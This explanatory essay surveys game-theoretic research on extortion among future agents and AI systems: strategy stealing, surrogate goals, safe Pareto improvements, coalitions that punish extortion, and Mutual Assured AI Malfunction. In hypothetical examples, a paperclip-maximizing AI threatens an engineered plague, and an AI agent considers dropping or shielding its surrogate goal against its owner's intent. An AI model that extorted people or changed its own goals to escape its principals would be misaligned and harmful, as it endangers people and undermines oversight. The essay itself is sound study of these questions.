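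The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an equivalent one that gains it about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it. If the AI makes money by trading, for example, a human group with an equally capable AI of its own can do the same, and the two differ only in how they use the money.

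Taylor's argument is about games with a fixed total, where one party's gain is always a loss for others. Equal positions in such a game guarantee equal shares of the total, but if the parties can destroy things, they guarantee only equal shares of whatever is left. Each of the 100 parties could threaten to wreck the world unless it received half, but at most two could get half. If they all meant it, the world would be wrecked and every party would get nothing.

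In a similar example from Christiano, 1 percent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split with the other 99 percent. The majority could build the same weapon, but that wouldn't help. Under Nash's rule, two sides that can each destroy everything divide it equally, whatever they started with, so the minority's share rises from 1 to 50 percent.

The minority gains here because it has little to lose, whatever its values. If people with good values were the 1 percent, they could profit from such a threat instead. Values matter because they affect who would make the threat and whether others would believe it.

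Christiano had no strong view about how serious this problem is, and considered strategy stealing a good enough approximation to act on. He added that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad without copying it. That would be harder in a world where conquest is not worthwhile, because the majority could not easily take over the minority's territory and remove the weapon.

### Scruples and weak points

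In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed other ways the assumption could fail, two of which are directly relevant to threats. Good agents may obey moral constraints, such as rules against lying or harming innocent people, that their rivals ignore. They may also have to protect something fragile, such as human bodies.

Christiano gives an example of this fragility. An AI that cared only about making paperclips could use the threat of an engineered plague against an AI working for people. The second AI has to keep people alive, partly because it may need to ask them what they want. Unlike a human extorter, a machine could not catch the plague, but machines depend on complex infrastructure, which could be the greater weakness.

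Recklessness can also be an advantage. Suppose two parties want the same star system, which is worth 100 to whichever gets it. One cares about the people who will live there, so the system is worth 70 to it even if the other party wins. The other gets nothing unless it wins. Either can try to grab the system, with a 60 percent chance of winning it and a 40 percent chance of destroying it.

The indifferent party would rather try this than give up, since the attempt is worth 60 to it on average. The caring party expects 60 from its own attempt and 42 from its rival's, but it gets 70 if it gives up the system. So it gives up the system, and the indifferent party wins without taking any risk.

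The caring party gives up the system only because it approves of most of what its rival would do there. If the rival planned to do something worthless with it, the caring party would also get nothing by giving up, and would have just as much reason to take the risk. Recklessness is therefore most useful against opponents who would not much mind losing.

Carlsmith admits that critics of the assumption have an easy task, because they can choose whichever rival makes good values look weak. Many bad values also come with rules, or with things their holders want to protect. For example, a cruel empire that would never risk damage to its holy places is also vulnerable to threats.

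Carlsmith is more optimistic about arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off, because all sides would gain by agreeing to stop. That reason does not apply to successful extortion, since the extorter would lose by agreeing to end it.

### What good values could lose

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers how the future could achieve most of its potential value even if few people hold the correct moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely way is trade between people with different values. For example, those who want an ideal society of a familiar kind could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to those who want to create as much wellbeing as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

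People with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Threats that people did carry out could also do enough harm to cancel most of the future's value.

People who refuse to extort others lose only the income they could have extorted, and they can still deter extorters by being willing to retaliate. But a known refusal to retaliate makes someone a target. If Bob has the same button as Alice, and she knows that his conscience forbids him to press it, he is no safer than if he had no button. Many moral views allow proportionate retaliation against an attacker, but fewer allow it against innocent people living under the attacker's rule.

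Some agents may also avoid extortion out of self-interest rather than conscience. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an agent might treat its own decision as evidence of what similar agents will decide. If it chooses to extort, others who reason the same way probably will too, and it could become their victim.

The value lost to carried-out threats depends on how much harm a unit of resources can do compared with how much good it can do. Suppose 1 percent of all resources go into carrying out threats and the other 99 percent into good things. If a unit used for threats does as much harm as a unit used for good things does good, the future loses only 2 percent of its potential value. If it does 99 times as much harm, the harm cancels all the good. That could happen if suffering matters much more than happiness, or if terrible things take far fewer resources to produce than wonderful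 ones.

On some moral views, there is also a limit to how good or bad the world can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill work out how good or bad a future would be on different views if a small but meaningful share of resources went to carrying out threats.

| How the moral view measures value | Would the future achieve most of its potential value? |
|---|---|
| Good has a limit, and bad does not count for much more than good | Probably |
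| Good has a limit, and bad counts for much more | Probably not |
| Good and bad have separate limits of equal size | No, the total would be about zero at best |
| Good has a limit, and bad has a separate, much larger limit or none | No, the total would probably be negative |
| Good has no limit | Uncertain, and unlikely if bad counts for much more |

The third row is bleak because a very large civilization would probably reach both limits. The small share of resources spent on harm could then offset everything else.

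Moorhouse and MacAskill do not estimate how often anyone would carry out a threat. They say they have not studied the subject deeply and that little has been published on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They expect superintelligent AI to make contracts much easier to enforce. Binding promises would help an extorter reassure its victims, but if the extorter had bound itself to a threat and the victim had bound itself to refuse, the threat could still be carried out.

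### Whether caring gives an agent more to lose

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. She could carry out the threat on her own land, with her own animals, so Bob couldn't stop her with walls or interceptors, or by scattering his habitats across space. Even if nobody could conquer or damage anyone else's territory, an agent that cared about what happened elsewhere could still be extorted.

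Values other than good ones can also have this weakness. Alice could threaten to insult a religious fanatic's god in her own galaxy, or to make perfect copies of a collector's rarest pieces. A kind community that cared only about its own members would be safe from such threats. But many people think good values include concern for suffering wherever it happens, and those who consider suffering especially bad would have the most to lose.

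Alice is indifferent to animals, so she has no qualms about harming them but also gains nothing from it. If Bob refuses, harming them only uses up resources she could have enjoyed. Her threat therefore has the same credibility problem as her threat to press her button, unless harming the animals takes almost no resources or other potential victims are watching.

### Whether indifferent agents are easy to buy off

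If most people in the future don't care about the welfare of digital minds, but could improve it with little sacrifice, a minority that does care could pay them a small amount to do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the possible gains from this kind of trade a significant reason for optimism. An extorter with modest wants might likewise settle for a small share, such as one galaxy out of billions.

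Paying for better treatment can also encourage worse treatment. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that someone can buy a caged bird to set it free. But a seller who learns that people will do this has a reason to catch more birds. Once the seller catches birds only to have them ransomed, the trade becomes extortion, and a buyer may be unable to tell when this happens.

Not every indifferent agent would have modest wants either. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that once people are rich enough to satisfy their limited wants, most resources will go to wants that are never fully satisfied. These could be selfish, such as a wish to own more galaxies. An extorter with such wants would always have a use for another payment, and one that would settle for a single galaxy would still have a reason to pretend it wanted more.

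### Whether refusing removes the disadvantage

A known policy of refusing threats could protect caring agents as well as it protects anyone else, if extorters believed it. Moral constraints might even help, because someone whose principles forbid giving in to blackmail may be more convincing than someone who recalculates with every new threat. A sense of fairness may have a similar effect, judging by the students who gave up money to resist an extortionate program.

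A compassionate agent loses more when refusing fails to deter a threat, so refusing has to prevent a larger share of threats to be better than giving in. If a carried-out threat is 100 times as bad for the victim as giving in, refusing has to prevent more than 99 percent of threats. Extorters may also doubt that a compassionate agent would let others suffer, and so test its resolve more often.

A policy of refusing threats is therefore least attractive to the agents that extorters most want to threaten, so some researchers have looked for ways to make failed threats less harmful.

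### Giving threats a harmless target

Surrogate goals are meant to draw threats away from what an agent originally cared about. One example is the concern about burned money that researchers gave to AI models. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

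In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent that fears death threats and makes itself care strongly about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters in diameter. If an extorter then threatened to make the sphere and the agent refused to pay, nobody would die. For someone who cares about suffering, this could remove the worst consequence of extortion.

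A good surrogate goal should concern something that almost never comes up except in threats, so that the agent doesn't waste resources on it. Threatening it should be about as easy and effective as threatening the original goal. If it is easier, the agent attracts more extortion. If it is harder, extorters have a reason to punish the agent for adopting it, and they would aim the punishment at what the agent originally cared about. Baumann also suggests making larger spheres worse than smaller ones, so that an extorter who wants a more serious threat can plan a bigger sphere without adding a death threat.

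Convincing extorters that the new goal is real is difficult, because people usually judge what others value by watching what they do. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that an agent shows it wants to live by avoiding danger every day, but gives no sign of caring about platinum spheres if it never does anything about them. It could make the goal believable by spending resources on preventing spheres, but that would be wasteful. AI systems might avoid this problem if others could inspect their goals.

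Extorters also know things that their victims don't, such as how easily they could carry out each threat. So to be reasonably sure of diverting threats, the victim has to make the surrogate goal a somewhat better target than the original one, which weakens its bargaining position.

The agent's owner may be tempted to cheat as well. Spheres do Bob no harm, so he would like his agent to refuse every sphere threat. Once Alice suspects this, she will go back to threatening his life. The agent may also want to drop the surrogate goal so that nobody can exploit it, or protect it with another surrogate goal. Baumann thinks the agent could avoid this by committing itself never to change its goals again, though he is unsure how it would do so.

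The scheme is harder to apply when more people are involved. If Bob's relatives also want him to live, Alice might prefer a death threat to a sphere threat, because it puts pressure on the whole family and not only on Bob. Oesterheld and colleagues note a similar problem when a threat would draw in a third party or when the victim could reduce the damage. In these cases, it is unclear what the equivalent surrogate threat would be.

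Even surrogate goals that worked perfectly would leave extortion profitable, so, as Baumann acknowledges, malicious agents could still use it to become more powerful.

### Agreements that make failure less costly

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this is true no matter how the parties would otherwise have behaved, so they don't have to agree on who would have won. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for people who send representatives to bargain for them and can jointly change the representatives' instructions.

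*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve, and if both dare, they crash and both suffer badly. The players can't just agree to make a crash harmless, because then both would always dare.

In this version the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, so the second player would never do it voluntarily. But 8 is more than the total of 6 that the players get when they avoid a crash without a concession, and a binding agreement lets them share the difference. Each player first declares "dare" or "swerve", and the agreement then fixes what they do and pay. For example, if the first declares "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays 3 in return. If both declare "dare",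 they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

| Declarations | First and second player's payoffs without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so whichever declaration was better before is still better, but by half as much. Nobody is worse off in any row. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players will choose as they would have without the agreement.

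The player who dares while the other swerves still does better than the other. If selection favored daring before the agreement, it would still favor daring afterwards, but only half as strongly. Agreements like this could save much of what failed threats would destroy, but they would not stop aggressive agents from gaining relative to others.

When there is no spare gain to share, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest involving an outsider. The players agree never to crash, but if both declare "dare", they pay the outsider enough to leave themselves as badly off as a crash would have. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance, and the players split the price. In one version of chicken, the right is worth 24 units if both dare and nothing otherwise, so if each player dares one time in six, it is worth two thirds of a unit on average. Nothing is destroyed, but the players must be able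 to pay the equivalent of the loss in money or other resources, which is impossible if the loss is being killed.

All these schemes need commitments that everyone can trust. The parties also have to find a suitable agreement, which Oesterheld and Conitzer proved is NP-complete under some assumptions, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another approach, in which computer programs bargain for their owners and replace a wasteful result with a better one if all of them are built to do so.

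There are often several possible improvements, and the parties may disagree about which to adopt. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made improvements available more often but tended to make it harder to agree on one.

### Punishing extorters together

Third parties could make extortion unprofitable by punishing it. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is 80 percent likely to pay her $4,750, and that she will have to spend $500 on pressing her button if he doesn't. Her threat is worth $3,700 on average. Now suppose ten neighbors each promise to spend $100 to do $500 of damage to anyone who makes such a demand. Alice would lose $5,000, more than she expects to gain, so she would have no reason to threaten Bob.

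The neighbors have to punish the demand itself. If they punished Alice only for pressing the button, her threat would still be worth $2,700 on average, because Bob would usually pay. An extorter could avoid punishment by insisting on secrecy, which some ransomware victims have reason to accept.

Each neighbor would also rather leave the punishment to the others, since eight would be enough. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a public good, which everyone benefits from but nobody wants to provide. The strongest members of a coalition may protect only themselves, as the United States did in 2025 when it stopped bombing the Houthis in return for the safety of American ships.

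Most agents should support punishing extortion as long as they don't know whether they will be extorters or victims. Those that become confident they will always be extorters will not. If supporters object to extortion as such, they will defend people with unusual values. If they object only to particular harms, extorters can safely threaten things that few others care about, but will make many enemies at once by threatening something widely valued.

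Where conquest is unprofitable, punishers can't seize an extorter's territory. They would have to either refuse to trade with the extorter or damage its territory, which may harm innocent people. Refusing to trade suits people with scruples, but it has little effect on an extorter that needs nothing from them. Weapons meant for punishing extorters can look much like weapons meant for extortion, so a coalition that builds them may frighten agents it never intended to threaten.

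### Threats that protect

The power to hurt can also protect people who only want to be left alone, whether their values are good or bad, just as nuclear weapons protect their owners from invasion.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply this idea to AI. They argue that the first country to build superintelligent AI might be able to dominate all the others, or might lose control of the AI, so rival countries would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals could secretly tamper with the project, launch cyberattacks on its computers or power supply, or bomb its data centers.

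The proposal's name for this situation is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If every government expects rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, none has much reason to attempt one. This is mainly deterrence by denial, since the sabotage would make the bid fail, but it depends on destruction being cheap. A data center is large, hard to hide and dependent on electricity and cooling, and rivals can disable it without capturing anything.

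Critics, including researchers at RAND, have replied that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear power retaliates after an obvious attack, whereas a government following this strategy would have to attack in peacetime, based on a guess about how close a rival was to success. Satellite images can show a data center being built, but not a better algorithm. The government could lose by waiting too long, or start a war over an ordinary research project by acting too early.

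The sabotage might also fail. A country could spread its computers over many sites, put them underground and keep copies of its software elsewhere, so an attack would only delay it. If the country had nuclear weapons, its rivals might not dare to bomb it.

Defenders of the strategy answer that sabotage can deter without being certain, because a government may hesitate to spend enormous sums on something its rivals could cripple. Governments could reduce the risk of mistakes by stating in advance what would provoke an attack and by allowing inspections. Hendrycks and his coauthors also recommend building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

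If the strategy worked, no single country could impose its values on the rest by reaching superintelligence first. But a government able to cripple a rival's data centers could also use that ability for extortion. It could demand a share of the rival's AI, or payment for leaving its computers alone, while claiming that it only wanted to prevent a bid for dominance. Clear rules about what would provoke sabotage would make such demands easier to recognize, and might help other countries unite against them.
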